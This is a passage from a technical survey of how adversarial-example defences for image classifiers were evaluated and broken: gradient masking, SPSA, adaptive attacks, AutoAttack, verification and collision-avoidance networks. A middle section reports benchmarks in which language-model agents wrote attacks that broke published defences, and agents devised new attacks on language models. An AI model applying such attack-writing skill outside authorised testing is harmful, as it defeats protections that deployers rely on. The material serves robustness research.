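| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | one-step attack only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

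The local intrinsic dimensionality detector measures how far a picture's internal representation lies from those of its neighbours and flags unusual pictures as adversarial. Its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. The inventors had tried to evade it by adding its score to the attack's objective, but gradient descent could not lower that score because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the picture changes. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and continued an ordinary attack past the point where the label changes, until the network was highly confident in the wrong label. The detector classified 97% of these pictures as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

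### Warning signs

An evaluator can often notice a masked gradient without knowing how to get round it. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should raise suspicion:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack, made without access to the network's parameters, succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
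- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Increasing ε does not increase the attack's success rate.

Each of these reverses an order that should hold if the attacks work properly. The thermometer encoding paper reported such a reversal. With adversarial training added, the network scored 80% under the inventors' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network.

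Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence works, and Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every case. They also recommend that evaluators use the most successful attack for each picture, rather than the one that does best overall. Suppose one attack fools a network on half the test pictures and another fools it on the other half. Either attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but choosing the better attack for each picture gives 0%, which is the correct figure because a real attacker can try both.

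### An attack without gradients

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year with different tools. If the gradient is missing or misleading, an attacker can estimate the slope by evaluating the network at nearby points. They did this with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. With m for the margin and h for a small distance, each step of the attack goes as follows:

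1. Draw n random directions v₁, …, vₙ, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value.
2. For each direction, evaluate the network at x + hvᵢ and x − hvᵢ, and compute gᵢ = vᵢ · [m(x + hvᵢ) − m(x − hvᵢ)] / 2h.
3. Average the gᵢ to estimate the gradient, and move x in the opposite direction to lower the margin.
4. Project x back into the ball.

The margin m = 3x₁ − x₂ shows why averaging the estimates works. The direction (1, 1) gives a slope of 2 and the estimate (2, 2). The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of 4 and the estimate (4, −4). Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, (3, −1), but their average equals it. Since h is a finite distance, the method can also detect changes that a derivative misses. In the rounding example, moving the pixel by 0.06 each way gives rounded values of 0.4 and 0.6, and the difference in margin shows the attacker which way to move the pixel.

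SPSA needs many evaluations of the network. Against the defences, Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps. In a separate test on an undefended ImageNet classifier, with up to 300 steps, the attack reduced accuracy from 75% to 0% when it used 8,192 directions per step, but only to 29% when it used 256. An evaluator who used too few directions could therefore have concluded that an undefended network was considerably robust.

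SPSA reduced accuracy from 15% to 0% against JPEG compression on ImageNet, with changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. Against PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps, it reduced accuracy to about 10%, from 75% under a one-step attack computed on the undefended network. PixelDefend is so slow that Uesato and colleagues could attack only 100 pictures, and they used a faster variant of the defence. Still, SPSA and BPDA have little in common and both reduced accuracy to near 10%, so neither result is likely to be an artefact of the method.

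Uesato and colleagues needed only PGD to break an image denoiser and a detector, once they applied it to the whole system. The high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans images before classification, had won the 2017 competition in which attackers could not inspect the defences. Accuracy was 75% in its inventors' "white-box" test, which computed adversarial examples on the classifier alone and then passed them through the denoiser. Because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, Uesato and colleagues could run PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

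One detector used a generative model to flag improbable pictures. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of unaltered pictures. Uesato and colleagues added the picture's improbability to the quantity that PGD minimizes, so that the attack searched for pictures that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of the resulting adversarial examples, and the generative model assigned them higher probabilities than the originals.

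### Defences that came with adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had made the evaluations reliable, they attacked thirteen defences selected from the three main machine learning conferences. They substantially reduced the reported robustness of all thirteen, using only techniques that were already well known.

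Three of the thirteen papers contained no real adaptive evaluation. Others reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the researchers who proposed each defence, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

The paper describes each attack from the first reading to the final result, including failed attempts. Two of the cases show quite different mistakes.

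### k-Winners-Take-All

This defence masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose k is 1 and a layer computes 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00. The layer passes on (3.00, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the input raises the second value to 3.01, the layer passes on (0, 3.01, 0), and every later layer receives something quite different. The inventors reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with ordinary training, and 50.0% with adversarial training.

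Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the defence's inventors had used. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction from a test image. Although the whole plot covered changes of at most 0.1% of the input, the curve consisted of small plateaus separated by jumps, so the gradient on one plateau gave no information about the next.

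They concluded that they needed the slope over a wider region. At each step they estimated the average slope around the current picture from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of ε. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The inventors also used black-box attacks, which should have exposed the problem. But they chose transfer attacks because they believed that adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network were the strongest kind available. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attack that queried the defended network itself, as SPSA does, would have been a much better test.

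### The Odds are Odd

This defence is a detector based on noise. Its inventors assumed that an ordinary picture keeps its label when someone adds random noise, while an adversarial example sits in a fragile spot and does not. Let m(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class, and let η be random noise. The detector computes how far the margin drops on average when noise is added,

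m(x) − E[m(x + η)],

and rejects the picture if the drop is too large for any of the other classes. The inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues looked separately at the margin before noise and the margin under noise. Suppose an ordinary picture has a margin of 6, which falls to 5 under noise, a drop of 1. PGD pushes the wrong label's score as high as it can, so its margin might start at 30 and fall to 15. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just past the boundary between two classes, where the margin might start at 0.1 and fall to −5. The detector flags both, the first because the margin starts too high and the second because it ends too low. The defence's inventors had also combined PGD with EOT, which finds examples that withstand noise, but this still left the margin before noise abnormally large.

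An attacker therefore needs a picture whose scores look ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered picture xₜ from another class and used PGD to bring the scores z of the altered picture x′ as close as possible to those of xₜ:

minimize ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A stronger version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the same objective was averaged over noise, the detector caught none, which is below the rate at which it mistakenly rejects ordinary pictures. The detector's inventors had used the right technique for handling randomness but had not applied it to this objective.

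Unlike k-Winners-Take-All, this paper showed none of the usual warning signs. Tramèr and colleagues expect that score matching would probably fail if the detector protected an adversarially trained network, because it is hard to make such a network produce the scores of a different class.

### Whether software can design the attack

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. The two cases above support this conclusion, because in both the researchers had to work out why the existing attacks failed before they could write a better one.

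Tramèr and colleagues needed much less insight to break several other defences. One trained a group of networks to disagree with one another, and its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01 under PGD with ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three repetitions cut it to 7%. A different standard attack, repeated a few times, cut it to 0%. A simple script could have tried all of these settings. Another defence compressed images before classifying them, and an existing attack broke it once they ran that attack through the compression step.

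Fixed collections of attacks have worked well on ordinary classifiers. According to *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (2026), standard attacks such as AutoAttack have largely settled how to evaluate image classifiers. Defences with unusual components are harder to evaluate because someone has to adapt the attack to those components.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can adapt attacks to specific defences. It used 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent, a language model that can write files and run code, received a defence and 1,000 pictures and had to return adversarial versions of the pictures. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its accuracy without an attack. In the March 2025 preprint,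 the best agent on real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 (21%). The best agent on simplified defences used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of the 24 (75%).

The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run on a picture and return class probabilities, made 22 of them differentiable, and produced a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Other failures came from misunderstanding the attack. For a non-differentiable step, one agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients and PGD stalled, the agent never found the correct fix,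 which Tramèr and colleagues thought needed a person.

These results were soon out of date. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. It broke only slightly more of the simplified defences than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but more than twice as many of the real ones.

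Breaking a defence in this benchmark is weaker evidence against it than breaking it with a hand-made attack. The threshold for success is generous, and the researchers warn that some implementations may use poor settings, so a success does not prove that the published defence fails. Some of the defences also have published attacks that the models could have seen in training, though giving an agent the attack paper did not noticeably help it.

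Work on language models, rather than image classifiers, supports the same conclusion. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave coding agents a library of more than 30 known attacks, and the agents wrote new algorithms that outperformed all of them. The agents did much worse without the library. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically generates attacks for a given defence, and it regained success against four of five defences that had held up against fixed attacks.

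Adaptive attacks can therefore be automated in some cases. No fixed attack works on every defence, as Tramèr and colleagues said, but an agent can write a new one for each defence, and agents did so for more than a third of real image defences in 2025. That figure probably understates what agents can do now, because it comes from models that are well over a year old and current ones are far better at programming. It is still unclear how close they come to a specialist on the hardest cases.

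### What the defences kept

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the reported accuracy of two of the nine defences from 2018. One was PGD training, by Mądry and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues list at 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The other was cascade adversarial training, whose reported accuracy was only about 15% at half that radius. Neither defence obfuscates gradients, and both teams had tested their networks with strong attacks from the start.

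Several of the broken defences kept some robustness when their inventors combined them with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30% accuracy under attack, which is worse than the 47% for adversarial training alone. The inventors had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one. Adding k-Winners-Take-All also removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, and PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained network.

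Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, blends each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the network's answers. Its inventors reported about 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%. The underlying adversarially trained network scored 42.5% on its own, so the defence did not weaken it, but nearly all the remaining robustness came from the training. Tramèr and colleagues did not run longer attacks because the blending meant each one took a lot of computation.

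Tramèr and colleagues show with their attacks that the original evaluations of the thirteen defences were inadequate. They are careful not to call the ideas behind the defences worthless, and other versions of those ideas might improve robustness.

A successful attack also refutes only claims of robustness to that kind of attacker. The inventors of the image transformations told Athalye and colleagues that quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones, may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the process works. That claim is legitimate if the paper states it and a defender could realistically keep the process secret. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a network more robust. They also argue that any convincing threat model should at least let the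 attacker query the network and know its architecture and training method. The denoiser's accuracy is 0% against an attacker who has the code and the parameters, but its victory in the 2017 competition remains valid because the attackers there had no access to the defences.

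## A PGD-trained image classifier measured by stronger attacks and by proof

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the PGD-trained network, a CIFAR-10 classifier from the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. Other researchers have kept attacking it since, so its record shows how far measured accuracy can fall when a defence does not depend on masked gradients. The threat model is the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255.

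Mądry and colleagues used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and made it ten times wider than the usual version. Network size affected the results of PGD training in their experiments, and some small networks ended up giving every picture the same label. They trained the large network against PGD with seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

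In the original evaluation, FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven-step PGD to 50.0% and 20-step PGD to 45.8%. Seven-step PGD examples left accuracy at 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy, and at 86.0% when computed on an undefended network. Longer attacks were therefore stronger than shorter ones, and attacks that used the network's own parameters were stronger than those that did not, whereas gradient masking often reverses these orderings.

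### Three points in three years

In July 2017 Mądry and colleagues invited anyone to attack another network they had trained in the same way (*cifar10 challenge*, 2017). They kept its parameters secret until December, then published them and began ranking white-box attacks. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues later took first place with MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that targets each wrong label in turn (*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, 2019). AutoAttack followed in 2020. The challenge network scores about a point higher under 20-step PGD than the one in the paper, so the figures below are not exactly comparable with those above.

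| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.14% |
| FGSM | December 2017 | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 random restarts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71% |
| MultiTargeted | October 2019 | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

Attacks stronger than the first PGD evaluation fooled the network on about 300 more of the 10,000 test pictures, or 3 percentage points. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues, the network's obscurity is at least 11.5 points to FGSM and at least 3 points to 20-step PGD. The first evaluation overstated robustness, but not by much. By contrast, thermometer encoding's accuracy fell to 0%. Mądry's network has no component that disrupts its gradient, and each better attack has fooled it on only a few more pictures.

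The last two figures in the table differ by a single picture, but both attacks include gradient searches towards each of the nine wrong labels, so they could miss the same adversarial examples. An attack that works differently is a better check. Uesato and colleagues had already trained their own network by Mądry's method and attacked it with SPSA, which does not need the gradient. If the training had masked the network's gradient in some subtle way, SPSA should have found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

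SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only two of the 1,000 pictures tested (0.2%). Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and the two attacks reached similar margins for almost every picture. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", since two attacks can both miss the same adversarial example. All these accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, which could still be well below 44%.

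### Attacks without settings to tune

PGD's result depends on choices such as the step size, and the inventor of the defence often makes those choices. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They built AutoAttack to run the same way on every network, with nothing for the evaluator to adjust.

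Their first change was to the step size. In standard PGD it stays fixed, and the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running the attack for longer achieves little. Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with a step of 2ε and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

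- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best point so far, so it explores the whole ball early in the run and later searches around that best point. The second rule breaks cycles like the one on Network A, where halving the step from 1 to 0.5 would have found the failure.

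The second change was to the loss. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that the network gives the correct label. With z for the scores, its gradient is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)·∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i·∇ₓz_i, summed over the wrong labels i.

If the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to 0 and the computer may round it to exactly 0. A network can reach this state without becoming any more robust. For example, if the scores for three labels are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct label first, the probability of the correct label is 87%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no decision, but the probability becomes 1 to within rounding error and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem.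 Almost every component of its gradient was zero and PGD hardly worked, until they divided the scores by a constant.

Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" are the scores):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. A positive value means the network's label is wrong.

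AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD on cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that carries the picture across the boundary to a given wrong label, again for nine labels.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the picture at random, keeps the changes that help and stops after 5,000 queries to the network.

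An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different kinds of search guards against a fault that defeats one of them. For example, vanishing gradients don't affect Square Attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers. In a separate comparison on 43 networks, the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Switching to APGD, which adapts the step size, lowered this to 54.0%, and switching the loss to DLR as well lowered it to 48.5%. The choice of loss, which many evaluators never reconsidered, therefore mattered more than the step size.

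Changing the attack's loss made little difference on Mądry's network. Under 20-step PGD, the network's accuracy was 47.04% with cross-entropy and 47.76% with a loss that works directly on the scores, so the alternative made the attack slightly weaker. This is what one would expect if the network's gradient was usable from the start.

### The public ranking

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 had 99 entries, including one undefended network, and Mądry's network ranked 79th. The leader was an adversarially trained network from 2024 that scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% without an attack. Its robust accuracy was almost 30 points higher than that of Mądry's network, and its ordinary accuracy was also higher. It is much larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic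 pictures. The leading networks still use adversarial training, so the improvement since 2017 has come largely from refining the method and scaling it up.

Even so, the best network in the table fails on more than a quarter of the test pictures when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

The table also gives the best known accuracy for each entry, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if another attack reduced accuracy further. Eleven entries from one line of adversarially trained networks were tested with both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, and adding MultiTargeted never lowered accuracy by more than 0.13 points. The larger drops below the AutoAttack figure occurred in networks with unusual components.

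| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading entry, adversarial training | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Adversarial training plus MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Adversarial training plus a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry's network | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse, an operator that simplifies a trained network's internal features, would have ranked first on AutoAttack alone, but it dropped to second when evaluators used APGD with BPDA. The network with a neural ODE block, a component that processes features by solving a differential equation, lost 7 points when the evaluators added examples computed on the network it was built from. A transfer attack that finds failures the direct attack missed is one of the warning signs from 2018.

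### A defence that misdirects the standard attack

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a much larger correction than these in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. They studied DUCAT, a defence that Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. DUCAT gives the classifier two outputs for each class, one real and one dummy. During training, the network learns to classify unaltered cat images as "cat" and adversarially altered ones as "dummy cat". In use, the system reports both as "cat".

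A standard attack tries to lift any other score above the score of the correct label. Suppose the scores are 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. The easiest way to beat "cat" is to raise "dummy cat", because training has made that the natural direction for an altered picture to move. The attack pushes "dummy cat" to 6, and the system still answers "cat". With K real classes and y + K as the dummy partner of y, the attacker has to satisfy a stricter condition:

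max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < highest score among all the other classes.

DAWA aims at this condition directly. At each step it maximizes a weighted sum of two losses, one for the real class and one for its dummy:

α · CE(z, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z, y + K), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K}))).

The weight α is close to 1 when the real class is ahead and close to 0 when the dummy is ahead, so the attack concentrates on whichever of the two currently keeps the picture from being misclassified. The constant c controls how sharply α switches. The losses use rescaled scores, for much the same reason that Croce and Hein introduced DLR.

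On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, DUCAT combined with PGD training had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. DAWA reduced accuracy below that by its third step and to 32.01% in 100 steps. A 1,000-step version that also targeted particular wrong classes reduced it to 29.52%. Yu and colleagues also tested DUCAT with two other forms of adversarial training, where accuracy fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

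The dummy classes seem to have made the network less robust than adversarial training alone would have. DUCAT's networks are ResNet-18s, and several adversarially trained ResNet-18s in RobustBench have over 50% robust accuracy. The dummy classes also illustrate a general weakness of fixed test suites. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which prevents careless evaluation, but its objective is also fixed, and it counts every label other than the correct one as a mistake. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and said it was not the ultimate attack.

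### Exact answers for small networks

For a small network, a verifier can measure robustness without relying on the strength of an attack. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three layers of 24 units to 97% accuracy on MNIST, and trained a second copy by Mądry's method. They used Reluplex, a sound and complete verifier, to find the smallest ℓ∞ change to a given image that would make a network assign it a given wrong label.

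The search works by bisection. It starts with an adversarial example found by an ordinary attack at distance d, so the minimum distance lies between 0 and d. Reluplex then checks whether any adversarial example exists within a distance between those limits. If it finds one, the upper limit falls, and if it proves there is none, the lower limit rises. The search stops when the limits are within 0.001 of each other. Carlini and colleagues ran it for ten pictures and nine wrong labels each. Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 searches on the PGD-trained network within the time limit, and 38 of the 90 on the ordinary one.

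Both networks have exact answers for 35 of these picture-and-label pairs:

| Network | Average distance found by the attack | True average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| PGD training | 0.180 | 0.165 |

PGD training multiplied the true minimum distortion by 4.2. This result does not depend on any attack, so no future attack can overturn it for these pictures. The attack's figures give a ratio of 4.3, so an ordinary evaluation would have been nearly right here.

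This comparison used the Carlini–Wagner attack rather than PGD, though both follow gradients over many steps. On average, the distances it found were within about 12% of the true minimum. Carlini and colleagues take the result as support for Mądry's conjecture that such attacks come close to the best possible. In many cases, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, and for the digit 9 on the PGD-trained network the gap ranged from 21% to 47%. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original picture pointed away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack settled in a different dip in the loss. Starting from random nearby points did not help much. A small step in the right direction did, but finding that direction required the verifier.

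For the 81 completed searches, the tiny PGD-trained network's minimum adversarial distortion averaged 0.193. Mądry's much larger MNIST network was trained at ε = 0.3 and kept 88.36% accuracy at that radius under the MultiTargeted attack. The tiny network has failures well inside that radius. This fits Mądry's finding that small networks gain less from PGD training, and it is a reason to be cautious about applying exact results from tiny networks to large ones. Carlini and colleagues say that their proof guarantees nothing at larger scale.

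Exact search became faster soon afterwards, an improvement that the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits to Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), among others. Exact verifiers are no longer limited to measuring distances for a few pictures. The one that Wong and colleagues used proved a small PGD-trained network robust on nearly all MNIST test pictures, though only at a small radius.

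### Why a robust network can resist proof

None of this extends to the CIFAR-10 network. Its true robust accuracy is at most 44.03%, but a verifier could probably prove robustness on almost none of the images, so the proven lower bound would be near zero. The computed ranges are too wide, and there are too many cases to check.

The ranges widen from layer to layer. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of average size 0.1, and each input may shift by up to r. Interval arithmetic must allow for all the shifts pushing the sum the same way, which would move it by 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r. If the next layers are similar, the bound grows to 100r after two layers and 10,000r after four. In the real network, all the shifts come from a single change to the picture, and many of them cancel. Shifts with random signs would typically move the sum by about r. An attacker can move it further than that,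 but not nearly as far as the interval allows.

Wide ranges then create unstable ReLUs, whose inputs might be positive at some points in the ball and negative at others. A verifier must approximate each unstable ReLU or split it into two cases, as with Network B. The network that Carlini and colleagues checked had 72 hidden units. A single layer with 160 filters applied at every position of a 32 × 32 picture, as in Mądry's network, has 163,840 units. If only one in a thousand of these were unstable, a verifier that split each unstable one could have to check about 10⁴⁹ cases.

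PGD training does little to prevent this because it lowers the loss at the points the attack reaches without directly tightening the intervals. A network can therefore become robust while its computed bounds stay too loose to be useful. Certified training penalises the bounds themselves, which tightens them. RobustBench includes one such network, with 32.24% of test pictures proved robust and 32.64% classified correctly under AutoAttack. The gap is 0.4 points, compared with as much as 44 for Mądry's network.

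The gap between the two bounds is the share of pictures that neither the attack nor the verifier could settle, so a wide gap is not evidence that a network is weak. The certified network's robust accuracy is known almost exactly, but it is low, and the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Judging by the attacks, Mądry's network may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. The better choice depends on whether the user needs a guarantee or the best available estimate.

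### What an average leaves out

Even an exact robust accuracy would give little information about individual pictures. It counts a picture that fails at 1/255 the same as one that fails at 8/255, and does not show whether some kinds of input are much easier to attack than others. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, from November 2026, borrows a method from privacy research to look for the worst cases. A canary here is a training picture that the auditor deliberately mislabelled.

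The audit of a network goes as follows:

1. Train a reference network on the original data.
2. For each training picture, find the reference network's margin m(x) between the correct label and the runner-up, the wrong label with the highest score. Estimate the lowest margin an attacker could reach as m(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓm(x)‖₁, where the last term is the sum of the sizes of the gradient's components.
3. Take the pictures with the lowest estimates, usually 1% of the training set, and replace their labels with the runner-up.
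4. Train a new network on the altered data, using the defence under audit.
5. Keep the canaries to which the new network gives the false label, and use 20 steps of PGD to push each one back to its original label.

The estimate in the second step uses the same straight-line approximation as FGSM. If a small change can restore the original label, the network's decision on that picture is fragile.

The audit used new ResNet-18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 by Mądry's method and others by two of its descendants. TRADES balances accuracy against robustness explicitly, and MART gives more weight to pictures the network gets wrong. With 1% canaries and ε = 8/255, the results were:

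| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success on ordinary test pictures | Canaries returned to their original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

Adding the canaries hardly changed accuracy under PGD, which was 49.4% for Mądry's method without them. Yet PGD reversed the network's decision on nine in ten of the canaries it had learned, and on 61% of them with changes of at most 4/255, half the permitted size. The three methods had almost identical robust accuracy but quite different results on this test. Results on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and two other architectures followed the same general pattern.

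The audit also covered two certified defences, one that trains with interval bounds and one that adds random noise. Canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary pictures (an average of 0.009 compared with 0.046 for the interval method), and some had none. But no attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the proofs held even on inputs chosen to be as difficult as possible.

It is less clear how far this result applies to an ordinary network. A canary carries a false label, and the network "fails" when it returns to the true one. This might be easy to cause when the network has memorised the false label despite training on thousands of similar pictures with true labels. The audit's control experiments also suggest this. When the auditors chose both the pictures and the false labels at random, the network trained by Mądry's method learned only 3% of the canaries, but PGD still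 reversed 80% of those. Careful selection mainly increased the number of false labels the network learned, and made much less difference to how easily PGD reversed them.

The result shows that adversarial training can leave particular inputs with very little protection while the average stays the same, but not how many correctly labelled pictures this affects. The auditor also has to control the training data, so they cannot use the method on a finished network such as the one Mądry and colleagues released in 2017.

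## Collision-avoidance networks checked against written safety properties

Verifiers can also check requirements that don't involve images or small perturbations. A long-standing test case is a set of small neural networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers can specify what such a network should advise in a class of encounters, such as those where the other aircraft approaches head-on. A verifier then searches for an encounter in that class where the network gives different advice.

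### The 45 networks and their ten properties

All large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns of collisions, and ACAS X is its planned successor. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises the aircraft when and how to turn. Its developers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. The paper considered this insufficient for the networks, because they could give faulty advice in situations that fall between the simulated ones.

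The system describes an encounter with seven quantities:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians, with positive angles to the left
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
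- the previous advisory

The first five are the inputs to each network. The last two determine which network the system uses, with one network for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and scores five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

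Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and forbids the network to advise "clear of conflict". With s for the scores, COC for clear of conflict, W and S for weak and strong, and L and R for left and right, it requires that

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
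then s_COC > min(s_WL, s_WR, s_SL, s_SR).

Property 8 applies to a single network, for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The intruder is behind and to the right, on a nearly parallel course. With so much time left, the network should either continue the weak left turn or advise "clear of conflict":

if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200,
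then min(s_COC, s_WL) ≤ min(s_WR, s_SL, s_SR).

Both properties have the form used for image robustness, with a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. But the input set here is much larger than a ball around one example, since the distance in property 8 runs from zero to ten nautical miles. A counterexample is also an encounter that an aircraft might have in ordinary flight, without any attacker.

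### How Reluplex searches

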